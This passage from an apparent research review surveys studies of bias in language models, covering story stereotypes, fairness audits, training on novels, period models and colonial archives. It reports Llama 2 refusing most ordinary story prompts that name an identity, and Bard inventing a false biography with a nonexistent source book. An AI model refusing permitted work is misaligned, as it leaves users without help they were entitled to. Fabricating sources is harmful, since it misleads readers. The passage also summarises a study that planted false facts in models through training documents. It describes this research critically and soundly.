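Naming a character's race in the prompt brings out stereotypes that counting roles would miss. *Marked Personas* (2023), an early study, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people from particular groups and identified the words that distinguished each group from the unmarked default, such as white people or men. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than human-written ones for the same prompts.

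In *Yet another algorithmic bias*, Bonil, Hashiguti and colleagues (2025) used close reading instead of word counts. They asked seven models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and the Brazilian model Sabiá, for a short story about a Black woman or a white woman, and collected 82 stories, 48 in Portuguese and 34 in English.

The Black heroines drew strength from their ancestors and inspired their communities. One, Ana, has inherited her determination from ancestors who survived slavery. The white heroines had personal problems and made fresh starts. One, Emily, unhappy in her office job, studies art and begins to sell her paintings.

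By Shieh and colleagues' measure, many of these Black women would count as dominant, since they lead and teach. Bonil and colleagues object that the stories give them little else to do and make them represent their past, which white women in the stories can leave behind. Both prompts named a race, but the models did not respond to the request for a white woman with stories about being white. This weakens the possible defense that a user who asks for a Black woman may want a story about being Black.

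The researchers then asked the models to find and remove any bias in their own stories. One model flagged the phrase "Atlantic breeze" because it might exclude readers who don't know that coast. In their rewrites, the models mostly changed the wording and kept the themes. This suggests that self-correction may not work well, at least in models from 2024.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The researchers do not report how many stories had each theme, and the person who interpreted the stories knew which prompt each one came from. The researchers say that the results do not generalise. A stronger test would remove the heroine's name and race from several hundred stories and ask readers to guess which prompt produced each one.

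### Models that refuse to write about identity

Some models avoided such stereotypes by not writing the story. *We Don't Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) tested a chat version of Llama 2 in English and the Swedish model GPT-SW3 in Swedish. The tests combined 51 templates, such as a story about someone going shopping, with 41 descriptions of a person, such as "a Muslim woman" or "a trans man".

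Llama 2 fully or partly refused 55.4 per cent of the prompts that named an identity, compared with 3.9 per cent of prompts about "someone" or "a person". The refusals in the second group all came from two templates, one about a loser and one about an untalented person. The simple program that the researchers used to recognise refusals agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of 200 test cases, so misclassification cannot explain the gap.

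The refusals did not consistently protect minorities. Llama 2 refused 9.8 per cent of prompts about "a man" but 92.2 per cent of those about "a white Christian", and when a prompt combined race with gender, it refused white characters more often than Black ones. Devinney and colleagues suggest that because people rarely state a majority identity, doing so makes the prompt look like one about identity, a subject that safety training had taught the model to avoid. These refusals are a kind of omission that affects users who ask for a character like themselves. Open-ended prompts are useful in an audit because a model that refuses to discuss race when asked can still give a struggling student a Latine name.

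GPT-SW3 had no comparable safety training and wrote about race freely. For a separate test, the researchers collected 900 Swedish stories about Black characters, 900 about white characters and 900 about Arab characters, on themes such as losing or a conflict with another person. They then examined the violent stories, excluding those in which both parties were explicitly the same race. The main character was the attacker in 78 of 93 stories about Black people, 60 of 93 about white people and 31 of 45 about Arabs. In 64 per cent of the violent stories about white people, the opponent was explicitly Black.

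Devinney and colleagues think this reflects an American view of race, which GPT-SW3 could have picked up from the large amount of English in its training data. The names support this explanation, since Sarah and John were by far the most common from both models, even though one model wrote in Swedish.

### OpenAI's test with users' names

The results of OpenAI's own audit are much more favourable. ChatGPT can remember a user's name, and Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) examined whether the name changes the answer in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They call this first-person fairness because it concerns the person using the chatbot, not people the chatbot describes or ranks.

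"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" tested ChatGPT by having it answer the same real requests for users with different names, such as John and Amanda. GPT-4o then compared each pair of answers, without being told which name went with which, and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype. One request used the abbreviation ECE, which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Answering a woman about education and a man about engineering would fit a stereotype.

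Answers also vary by chance, so some pairs will fit a stereotype and others will reverse it even if the name has no effect. The researchers therefore subtract the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the share that fit it. If 300 of 10,000 pairs fit the stereotype and 290 reverse it, the score is 0.1 per cent.

Across random English requests, the score for gender was below 0.1 per cent for all six models. Story-writing was the worst of the 66 tasks that the researchers examined separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2 per cent on it, while the newer models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The final models' scores were 3 to 12 times lower than before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

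The results for race are less certain. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), a summary for general readers, GPT-4o agreed with human raters more than 90 per cent of the time about gender but less often about race. Low scores for racial stereotypes could therefore mean that GPT-4o missed some of them.

### Why the two audits disagree

Most of the disagreement arises because the audits measure different things. A model can treat all its users equally and still portray one group as dependent every time. If a chatbot gave every user the same story, in which John tutors Maria, OpenAI's score would be zero because users called John and users called Maria would get identical answers. In Shieh and colleagues' study, the same story would add to the evidence of subordination.

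The two studies' choice of requests widens the gap between their results. OpenAI averaged over everything people ask, including sums and computer code, where a stereotype has little chance to appear. Shieh and colleagues used only stories, and their subordination ratios come entirely from prompts that require one character to depend on another. But they cite an analysis in which creative writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, at 21 per cent of conversations, so an average over all requests understates what many users see.

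The two teams also report different kinds of number. Juan's ratio is as high as 184 even though he was the struggling student in only 3 per cent of the stories. In a million pairs of answers, even a score of 0.1 per cent means a surplus of 1,000 that fit a stereotype.

OpenAI's audit could use real conversations, but outsiders cannot see them to check the results, and both the models and the rater were OpenAI's own products. Shieh and colleagues had to invent their prompts, but they published all 500,000 stories. OpenAI did release the hidden instructions that give its models a user's name, so outside researchers can run a similar test. They could send the unequal prompts under the names John and Maria, count who needs help in the stories, and check whether the results differ between the two.

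## What models learn from novels and old books

Most language models learn partly from novels, so fiction may be one source of the roles they give to characters such as John and Maria. Training on fiction could lead a model to treat invented people and events as real, or to absorb assumptions in novels about real people, such as who cleans the house. These errors can occur separately. For example, a model may correctly say that Mrs Danvers, the housekeeper in Daphne du Maurier's *Rebecca*, never existed, but still make every housekeeper in its own stories a woman.

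Developers have trained language models on novels since at least 2018. That year, OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance or fantasy. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, explain that researchers liked the collection because it had whole books with their sentences in order. Many developers also believe that fiction covers almost every kind of social situation. Later collections were larger. Meta trained LLaMA on roughly 170,000 books, about a third of them fiction, according to an investigation in *The Atlantic* that Roland and So cite.

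Models learn some novels better than others. In 2023 Kent Chang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, hid characters' names in short passages and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to supply them. The models did best on out-of-copyright classics and popular science fiction and fantasy, which people often quote online. They did badly on novels by Black writers and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

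### Whether models take fiction for fact

A model can learn facts about events that never happened. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 100 events, with their own people and places, and describe them in news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, social media feeds and company documents. They then trained several Llama and Gemma models further on a mixture of 5 per cent invented documents and 95 per cent ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions about the events. They counted only questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. The models' scores rose, and the larger models gained most. Models trained further on web text alone did not show this improvement.

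The models learned least from plain lists of the invented facts, even though they soon memorized the lists almost completely. They learned more from documents that retold the same event in different styles. If novels work the same way, models will learn more about a character whom reviews, encyclopedias and fan sites also describe than about one who appears only in the book. That would fit the 2023 finding about often-quoted novels.

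When the researchers left out every document about a third of the events, the models still improved on questions about those events, though slightly less. Since the models never saw those facts, part of the improvement had another cause. They may have learned what kinds of names and details GPT-4o tends to invent, which would help them guess the right option.

A model can also answer correctly without treating the event as real, just as someone who has read *Rebecca* can describe Manderley without believing that the house exists. The documents looked like ordinary web pages, with nothing to mark them as invented, and the questions were only about what happened.

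Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a more direct test, which Peter Nutter and colleagues had devised. They ask a model "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and write the first words of its answer, "It is". They then compare the probabilities that the model gives to two possible next words:

p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

If the model gives "real" a probability of 30 per cent and "fictional" 10 per cent, p(real) is 0.75. The researchers average this over three wordings of the question and three versions of the standing instructions. They do the same for 24 famous fictional names and for 24 real names of a similar kind, pairing Hogwarts with Eton and the planet Tatooine with Mercury. Their measure is the difference between the two averages:

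reality separation = average p(real) for real names − average p(real) for fictional names

A score of 1 means the model tells the two kinds apart perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't distinguish them at all. The subtraction cancels out any general tendency to answer "real".

Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.992 on the test. It scored 0.938 on 24 names the researchers invented, such as a mineral called orrenite. So even a small model hardly ever mistakes famous fiction for reality when asked about it. However, the question itself raises the possibility that the name is fictional, and one of the names, "InGen, the company from Jurassic Park", identifies its fictional source. The test also doesn't measure whether a model might include a scene from a historical novel in its answer to an ordinary question about history.

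Sutradhar and Roger also tested 25 versions of the model, each of which they had trained on 10,000 documents that presented a single false fact as true. These versions still recognised famous fiction, with an average score of 0.925. On the made-up names the score fell to 0.620, because the average p(real) for those names rose from 0.008 to 0.343. Training on false documents about one subject had made the models more likely to treat unrelated made-up names as real.

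Models probably still treat Hogwarts as fictional because so much other text describes it as fiction. The risk that they mistake invented material for fact is therefore likely to be highest when few people have written about it, as with an obscure novel or a fake memoir. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since its documents imitated factual writing and were not novels.

### Two models, one trained without novels

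To find out what else a model learns from fiction, Roland and So trained two copies of BERT, a model that fills in a hidden word in a passage by using the words on both sides of it. They trained each copy from scratch on two billion words. One copy had only Wikipedia articles, while the other had 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. All other settings were the same, so the main difference was that novels replaced a quarter of the Wikipedia text.

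The researchers then hid words in passages that neither copy had seen and counted how often each one's first guess was right.

| Test passages | Wikipedia only | Wikipedia and novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

Training on novels lowered the second copy's score by two percentage points on Wikipedia and raised it by 12 on fiction. Roland and So also express the gain on fiction as 1.03 bits per word. One bit corresponds to a doubling of probability, so the copy trained on novels typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the other copy did.

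Even on Wikipedia, the copy of BERT trained on novels was better at guessing about two dozen words, including "you", "he", "her", "know", "want", "eyes" and "could". Its gains were in pronouns, which refer back to somebody the text has already introduced, and it was worse at guessing personal names such as "Michelle". This is at odds with the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's argument that the invented proper name is the central device of the novel. Roland and So conclude that novels teach a model to keep track of people, and of what they think and want, through a passage.

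The sentences the two copies generated differ in the same way. Those from the Wikipedia copy are about elections, nesting birds and chart positions. About half of the 50 sentences from the other copy contain dialogue, such as "when i die, you will be my wife", and another quarter describe what a character thinks or does.

Roland and So then looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had helped most, and read the top passage from each of 50 authors. All 50 passages have more than one character, and nearly all have at least one man and one woman. Most come from a turning point in the story. In one, a man clenches his jaw at a woman's hospital bedside and then agrees to fetch her dinner. In another, the narrator obeys a sexual command. Men only slightly outnumber women, but the researchers argue that how men and women exert power over each other in these scenes matters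 more than how many of each there are.

The prediction scores are solid evidence that novels changed what the model learned about people, but the argument about power is weaker. Roland and So do not count who commands and who obeys in the 50 passages, or compare these passages with ones where the novels did little to improve prediction. Many of the books are romances, so almost any passage from them might show a man and a woman in a tense conversation. Because the passages come from the novels themselves, they show which scenes the model became better at predicting, but not whether it would put a man in charge in a scene it wrote itself.

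Researchers could test the two copies directly by hiding "he" and "she" in sentences where one person gives another an order. They could then check whether the copy trained on novels predicts that a man is giving the order more often than the other copy does.

Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, ran a similar test with a single model, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They hid the words "man" and "woman" in sentences from 700 novels of the 20th century and recorded the model's five most likely substitutes. When the hidden word was "woman", 16.8 per cent of the substitutes were masculine, and when it was "man", 8.2 per cent were feminine. In a second collection of 336 mostly 20th-century works of science fiction, the figures were 17.2 and 9.5 per cent. They had first removed sentences in which "man" meant humanity in general, so this older usage does not explain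 the difference.

RoBERTa also filled in words for religion, race or sexuality far more often when the hidden word was "woman" than when it was "man". This resembles the male default in picture captions. Some of the imbalance may arise because masculine words are more common in English text. The study cannot show that novels are responsible, because RoBERTa had also learned from news and web pages and the researchers did not retrain it on the books they tested.

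### One model for each decade of bestsellers

If models absorb assumptions from fiction, models trained on novels from different decades should differ. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) tested this with BookPAGE, a collection of 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019, with 64 to 97 from each decade. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B for each decade, producing 21 models.

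To check that the fine-tuning had worked, the researchers asked the 1950s copies to complete sentences about the period and measured what share of the names in the answers also appeared in the books. For Llama, the share rose from 0.4 per cent before fine-tuning to 23 per cent after.

The prompts avoided gendered words. In one, the speaker goes out to work, and the model has to finish the phrase "the house is cleaned and maintained by". Another begins "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Every model completed each prompt 50 times, and GPT-4 then recorded the gender of the person in the role.

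Averaged over the seven decades, Llama's copies had a woman clean the house in 35 per cent of answers and a man in 7 per cent. The other answers mostly gave no clear gender. Gemini's copies had women in 25 per cent and men in 8 per cent, and Mixtral's were similar. The researchers' best-known result concerns chief executives in the answers from Llama:

| Decade of the novels | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
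| 1950s | 8% | 60% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% |
| 1980s | 4% | 62% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% |

The rise from 8 to 22 per cent is from four answers to 11. If the two models were equally likely to name a woman, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues link the jump in the 1990s to third-wave feminism, but that jump is from two answers to six. Their finding on same-sex couples also calls for caution because the counts are small, rising from none of the 50 answers in the 1980s to five in the 2000s.

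GPT-4's labels add to the uncertainty. The researchers checked 50 of them by hand and found four mistakes, the same as the number of women among the 1950s chief executives. They also trained only one copy of each model per decade, so it is unknown how much two copies trained on the same books would differ. Larger samples would be easy to collect, since a model can answer the same prompt thousands of times.

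The direction of the trend is still plausible. Women did gain more senior jobs over the period, and direct study of novels also points to change. Liu and colleagues recount that Ted Underwood, David Bamman and Sabrina Lee found that, over two centuries, it became harder to guess a character's gender from the words used to describe the character.

It is less certain that the answers come from the novels. The term "CEO" does not occur in the 1950s books in BookPAGE, so the 1950s model's answers about chief executives must come partly from its original, modern training. Madhusudan and colleagues consider it an advantage that they can ask the model about roles the books don't mention, but its answers about those roles can't simply reflect what the books say.

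Llama's 1950s copy made a mathematician Black in 28 per cent of answers and white in 20 per cent, while its 2010s copy made the mathematician Black in 6 per cent. The researchers attribute this decline to the under-representation of Black scientists in recent fiction. But American bestsellers of the 1950s are very unlikely to have had more Black mathematicians than white ones, so something other than the books probably produced the 28 per cent figure. The decline is therefore weak evidence about fiction.

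Madhusudan and colleagues argue that the books are the main cause of the patterns in the models' outputs, because all three models ended up with similar ones, such as female nurses and male chief executives. But models that weren't fine-tuned on the books also tend to make nurses women and chief executives men, so agreement on those jobs is weak evidence that the books are responsible. On race and religion, fine-tuning pushed the models in different directions. The fine-tuned copies of Llama mentioned Islam and Christianity less often than the original model, while Gemini's mentioned them more often. BookPAGE is useful for suggesting questions that historians could investigate in the novels, which is how the researchers describe its purpose.

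### Models that learn only from old text

Developers train a period model from scratch on text written before a chosen year, which avoids the problem of underlying modern knowledge. Several teams have built such models. The table gives their sizes in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Text it learned from | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | Mainly British, 1800–1875 | 1.2 billion |
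| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | Up to 349 million |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Versions ending between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion |
| talkie | English, before 1931 | 13 billion |

Such a model has no knowledge of later events to suppress. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gave the largest Polish model the start of a sentence about when the Berlin Wall fell. The model completed it with the year 1896 and an account of a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. When prompted in the same way about when Poland joined the European Union, it answered 1669 and treated the union as one between dynasties.

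Later text can still end up in the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that TypewriterLM could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced the answer to a publication that began before 1913 and ran for decades, but which the library catalogue listed under its first year. They also report that talkie could name the American president of 1936, although its training text should have ended in 1930. These leaks are easy to spot because the events have dates. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could also leak in and would be much harder to detect. Historians therefore can't assume that a surprisingly tolerant sentence from a 1913 model reflects the attitudes of that time.

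Most period models are also weak, because so little old text survives in a form computers can read. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about events before their cut-off years, and counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right year and some accurate information not in the question. The better version of TypewriterLM answered 6.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and talkie 34.5 per cent. TimeCapsule got none of its 394 questions right.

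In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) prompted their model with the word "computer", and it continued with a description of an enlarged and infected lung. They see a chain of Victorian associations, from calculation to statistics, then to mortality tables and disease. A simpler explanation is that the prompt gave the model little information, so it continued as if from one of the more than 10,000 medical texts in its training data, and one continuation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

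### The prejudice that period models reproduce

Some of the skew in period models is visible in their training data. In TimeCapsule's 16 billion words, Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones, a ratio of 4.99 to 1. Fiction is only a small part of the cause, since novels and other literary fiction make up about 7 per cent of the documents, while parliamentary and legal papers make up 37 per cent. Men held all the seats in Parliament and nearly all the public offices, so records of public business would be full of "he" whatever novelists wrote about.

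India appears in these documents about 111,000 times, more often than Ireland, Scotland or Italy. According to Grigorian and Yaghoobian, most distant territories appear as places for the British to administer, trade with, convert or fight over.

To see whether TimeCapsule had learned such attitudes, they mapped how close together it places 50 words connected with civilisation and empire. "Progress" lay near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary". In a modern BERT model, it lay near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The contrast fits what historians know of Victorian writing, but the map is rough evidence. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts distances, and BERT differs from TimeCapsule in design as well as in the age of its text.

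Kocur's evidence comes from generated text. Two of the Polish models wrote antisemitic columns when given the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the newspapers of the time. The smaller model reproduced a stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. The larger one wrote in the style of a population study and invented its numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province three lines away.

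That prompt asked for the subject, so its results show only that the models can write this way. For a fairer test, Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of passages that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The larger model brought up such a group in 320 of them, or 12.4 per cent. Of these, 32 were read by hand in random order, and three were prejudiced. If the same share holds for the rest, about 1.2 per cent of all the continuations contain prejudice against a group. Because only 32 were read, the true figure could be between about 0.4 and 3 per cent.

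Kocur also tried using AI judges to extend the count. Five modern language models scored 301 continuations against the same written definition of prejudice, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. Kocur therefore relied on the hand reading alone. A study that leaves such judgements to one AI model risks a result that depends on the model chosen, especially when the text is old and its insults are no longer familiar.

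There is less evidence about the other period models. Luo and colleagues say that TypewriterLM may produce offensive content, but their main tests measure knowledge, reasoning and the ability to follow instructions.

### Whether to clean period models

Grigorian and Yaghoobian argue for leaving the prejudice in the models, a policy they call "archival honesty". They reason that scholars want to study how Victorians justified empire, and a model that can't connect progress with conquest is useless for this. Kocur makes the same case for the Polish models, treating their antisemitism as evidence that they learned the language of their sources faithfully.

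There is also a technical argument against ordinary safety training. Developers usually make a model safer, and teach it to answer questions, by training it on answers that people or AI models write today, which bring in modern words and attitudes. To avoid this when teaching TypewriterLM to answer questions, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Ordinary safety training would undo that work and leave historians unsure which attitudes belonged to the period.

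Grigorian and Yaghoobian go too far, however, when they say that correcting the bias would falsify the historical record. The record consists of the books and newspapers, and changing a model does not alter them. The model produces new text. Its figure of 700,000 foreign Jews may never have appeared in any Galician newspaper, and a historian who wants to know what the papers printed has to read them.

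The case for guardrails depends on who sees the output. Kocur distinguishes documented files that researchers download from a chatbot that may produce antisemitic sentences for members of the public who didn't ask for them, and advises against any public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what the model is. Luo and colleagues promise warnings and guardrails in future releases. Even Grigorian and Yaghoobian do not want historically faithful models widely used as chatbots.

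Convincing period style increases the danger because readers may mistake invented text for a real source. Grigorian and Yaghoobian showed two scholars of English 20 paragraphs, half genuine and half generated by TimeCapsule. One scholar identified all the generated paragraphs, while the other accepted four of the ten as genuine. Both rejected some real Victorian prose, including passages by Trollope and Dickens. Two readers are too few to estimate an error rate, but if specialists can make such mistakes, a member of the public may well believe an invented statistic about Jews written in the style of 1900.

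The two sides are closer than the talk of honesty and safety suggests. A filter on outputs leaves the model unchanged, so historians could use the unfiltered version while the public used the filtered one. But the filter would have to be good at recognising old forms of prejudice, and the disagreement among Kocur's five AI judges suggests that existing models are poor at this. A filter that missed the tavern-keeper and blocked every mention of Jews would fail both groups, and would do further harm by removing Jewish life from the period.

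Restricting downloads to researchers would be a stronger measure, but TimeCapsule, the Polish models and TypewriterLM are all already online. Kocur attaches terms of use, which depend on people's willingness to follow them. Even if downloads were restricted, someone could still build an unfiltered model of this size, because training the three Polish models cost about 104 dollars and the scanned texts are on the Internet Archive. Limits on access make more sense for the larger period models, which cost more to reproduce and write more convincingly.

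With or without a filter, the models learned from the same people's writing. TimeCapsule's texts come mainly from British authors and institutions with access to print, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class and colonised people are under-represented in them. If a historian asks TimeCapsule about a housemaid or an enslaved labourer, the answer will draw mostly on what employers, officials and travellers wrote.

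## Colonial photographs and the lives of enslaved people

Officials, traders, slave owners and showmen produced most of the surviving records of colonised and enslaved people. As with the Victorian books used for TimeCapsule, the people described had little say in what the records contain. A model that captions or summarises this material may repeat the prejudices in it. When a user asks about someone whom the records barely mention, the model can only output a statement that the information is missing or made-up details.

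### Captions for photographs of human zoos

Between the 1870s and the 1930s, fairs and zoos in Europe and the United States exhibited colonised people, often in imitation villages. Historians call these exhibitions human zoos. *‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) tested how one commercial image generator, Midjourney v6, describes photographs of these exhibitions. In July 2024 the researchers submitted 134 photographs, which they chose from those that appear on many websites because Midjourney had probably been trained on them. Midjourney's moderation filter rejected 34. Sixty of the remaining 100 showed people from Africa.

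Midjourney's "describe" function turns a picture into text that a user could enter as a prompt for a similar picture. The researchers collected 20 of these captions for each photograph and coded all 2,000 for five kinds of representational harm.

| Harm | Examples of what counted | Share of captions |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural erasure | Naming the wrong people, calling their clothes rags, describing a forced show as a festival | 54.5% |
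| Essentialism | Blanket terms such as "tribal", or loincloths that are not in the picture | 41.6% |
| Othering | Words such as "exotic", "savage" and "primitive" | 28.4% |
| Infantilisation | Calling adults children, or saying that they are playing | 26.8% |
| Dehumanisation | Describing people as animals, monsters or objects | 11.1% |

A caption could show several harms, but only 202 showed three or more. If each harm counts once per caption, at least 1,320 of the 2,000 captions must have shown at least one.

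A 1905 photograph shows six Congolese adults whom a game hunter had brought to London by force. Midjourney described them as children and the hunter as their teacher or caretaker. In a 1958 photograph from Belgium's last human zoo, a white crowd feeds a Congolese girl over a fence, and one caption presented this as a scene of inclusion. Ota Benga, a Congolese man, was exhibited at a fair in St. Louis in 1904 and displayed in a cage with monkeys at the Bronx Zoo in New York in 1906. The captions for a photograph of him included "vampire" and "very feral African boy".

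The figure for dehumanisation is the most informative, because calling a person a monkey is demeaning however it is interpreted. Cultural erasure is a much broader category that includes ordinary mistakes, such as taking North Africans for Indians, and captions that describe a staged scene as daily life. A person who saw only the photograph might make that second mistake too, because the organisers designed the scenes to look that way.

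The study also has no comparison group. Some captions were nonsense, including one that mentioned "a great cucumber", so Midjourney may have described many old photographs badly. Captions for photographs of white visitors at the same fairs would show how much of the error was specific to colonised people. One researcher did all the coding, and the team acknowledges that assigning the categories is partly subjective.

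The captions' colonial tone could have come from several sources. Alenichev and colleagues think old descriptions reached the training data through newspapers, museum labels and jokes, but say they can only speculate about the route. The model had probably also learned from Midjourney users' prompts, because some captions contained formatting codes that users add to them. The people who wrote those prompts may simply like words such as "mysterious" and "exotic". In the closest match the researchers found between an old caption and a new one, both describe people from Cape Lopez, in present-day Gabon, as "savages". But the old caption is printed on that picture, and Midjourney seems to have read it.

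*A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) examines VaBiKo, a collection of historical photographs whose catalogue has fields for ethnic group, keywords, people and places. Such fields can also preserve categories that colonisers imposed, and an AI system that uses them to find or describe pictures may present an old label as a fact about the person. An archive could reduce this risk by storing who assigned each label and when, so that the label remains a record of what a colonial official thought.

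### Gaps in the records of slavery

*Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022) describes a similar bias in written records from the 17th and 18th centuries. Colonial administrators, traders and slave owners wrote these records in their own interest, often knowing little about the people they enslaved. Many records give only a first name or none. The Northeast Slavery Records Index, an online database covering the American states from Pennsylvania to Maine, has 750 records for "Peter", according to Benton (2023), who co-directs it. Working out which records concern the same man takes great skill and patience.

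First-hand testimony has its own bias. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration, an American government agency, paid interviewers to record the memories of people who had been enslaved. In *I ain't tellin' white folks nuthin*, Kambhampati (2018) found that the people interviewed spoke much more about whipping and slave patrols when the interviewer was Black. Most of the interviewers were white, so a model trained on the full set of interviews would portray slavery as milder than it was.

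The literary scholar Saidiya Hartman responded to such gaps in 2008 with a method she called critical fabulation. The writer starts from the surviving documents, retells events from the viewpoint of people who barely appear in them, and makes clear which parts of the story are speculation. Hartman's example was Venus, a girl who died on a British slave ship. A court tried the captain in 1792 for murdering Venus and another girl and acquitted him, but the trial record contains almost no information about Venus.

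Hartman considered writing a scene in which the two girls were friends and comforted each other, but decided against it because it would mainly have consoled Hartman herself. Critical fabulation therefore includes leaving some gaps unfilled, which matters when researchers try to automate the method.

### Language models as gap-fillers

*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) proposed using language models for this kind of work. Confabulation here means filling in missing information with a coherent story. Scholars cannot search a large archive by hand for every gap, but a model could suggest several events that fit the surrounding evidence for a historian to judge.

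A real gap in the records has no known answer, so the researchers tested models on events that the records do document. They used a digital archive of 20,686 documents on Black thought and storytelling, from the early 1700s to modern times. To prevent models from answering from memory, they removed documents that overlapped heavily with the public training data of the OLMo 2 models and chose 156 people whose names were rare or absent in those data.

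OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a timeline of each person's life from the remaining documents, usually with about six one-sentence events. Three specialists in African American studies checked a sample and judged 98.3 per cent of the events accurate, but only two thirds of the timelines included the most significant events.

The researchers hid one event at a time and asked other models to supply it, given the rest of the timeline and a date range. A separate program scored how similar the model's event was to the recorded one, and an answer counted as correct if

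similarity(generated event, recorded event) ≥ 73.13

where 100 would be a perfect match. A history student had labelled sample answers as similar or different, and the researchers chose the threshold that best reproduced those labels.

The best model, GPT-5-chat, scored 51.0 per cent with the basic instructions and 59.7 per cent when the prompt also named the type of the missing event and encouraged creative answers. Most of the other models stayed below 50 per cent. The researchers conclude that prompts that steer models towards invention reliably help, but their results are mixed. One such prompt, taken from a test of hallucination, lowered GPT-5-chat's score to 35.9 per cent.

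These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often a vague, generic event would pass. The smallest OLMo 2 model, with about a billion parameters, got 24.7 per cent, so perhaps a quarter of the events are easy to guess. Even if GPT-5-chat did as well on real gaps, about four in ten of its suggestions would be wrong, and a historian could not tell from the score which ones. Real gaps are probably harder to fill, because each of the 156 people appears in at least three documents, while Venus has a few words in one trial. Many of the documents also date from after slavery.

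Accuracy varied widely with the type of event. Averaged over the models, it was 44.8 per cent for a person's position or role but 24.9 per cent for thoughts, opinions and changes of mind. The low accuracy on thoughts is a serious limitation, because slave owners sometimes recorded an enslaved person's work but hardly ever what the person thought.

A model also earns no credit on the test for leaving a gap open. Microsoft's phi-4 often refused to invent an event when given the hallucination prompt, and scored 4.9 per cent. Hartman's decision not to write the scene between the two girls would have scored zero. A better test would include both gaps that the surrounding evidence can fill and gaps that it cannot, and would score models on whether they can tell the difference.

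### Accounts written from real records

In June 2023 Benton tested whether ChatGPT, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard could write accurate accounts of enslaved people. Benton asked the chatbots about five well-documented people and requested summaries of slavery in Albany, New York, and Worcester, Massachusetts.

Eleven of the 15 answers about people were either refusals or reports of finding nothing. Bing gave two acceptable accounts, both based on web pages that it linked to. Bard gave the remaining two answers. It was correct that a bill of sale existed for Flora, an enslaved woman in Connecticut, but dated it to 1761 instead of 1735 or 1736.

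Bard's other account, of John Cox, was almost entirely false. Cox escaped from an owner in Mamaroneck, New York, and later left for Nova Scotia with the British. Bard wrote that he had worked in tobacco fields, been beaten and swum across the Potomac, which runs between Maryland and Virginia. It cited a book based on a manuscript by Cox. Neither the book nor the manuscript exists, and Cox could not write. The invented details come from the familiar story of a Southern plantation, whereas slavery in the Northeast mostly took place in households, small businesses and small farms.

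The summaries of the two towns were no better. Bard's output for Albany listed the index as its source and gave a total of over 1,200 records, but the index has 916 for the city and 2,765 for the county. When asked for examples, Bard gave Quock Walker, whose lawsuits helped end slavery in Massachusetts, not New York.

Walker also appeared in answers about other people in a test at Northeastern University's NULab. In early 2024 a researcher asked ChatGPT two questions about each of 20 enslaved New Englanders, asking each question twice. ChatGPT identified the person correctly in 39 per cent of the 80 answers and failed to identify them in 50 per cent. In the other 11 per cent it described someone else, often Walker.

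ChatGPT mostly recognised people who had gone to court for their freedom. Its accounts treated freedom almost entirely as a legal matter and usually ended with emancipation. Only one answer mentioned something specific to enslaved women, which was that a child's legal status followed the mother's. The accounts also left out most of the violence. Part of this skew probably comes from the archive, since court cases produced many of the surviving records. However, the researcher had taken all 20 names from recent scholarship that says more about their lives.

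The companies have since replaced these chatbots, and newer ones are much better at searching the web. They would probably find John Cox, but they may not be able to distinguish 750 records for "Peter". Benton asks developers to build chatbots that can search archival databases directly. Until then, the index will keep linking records to a person only where the evidence supports it.

### Chatbots that speak as historical people

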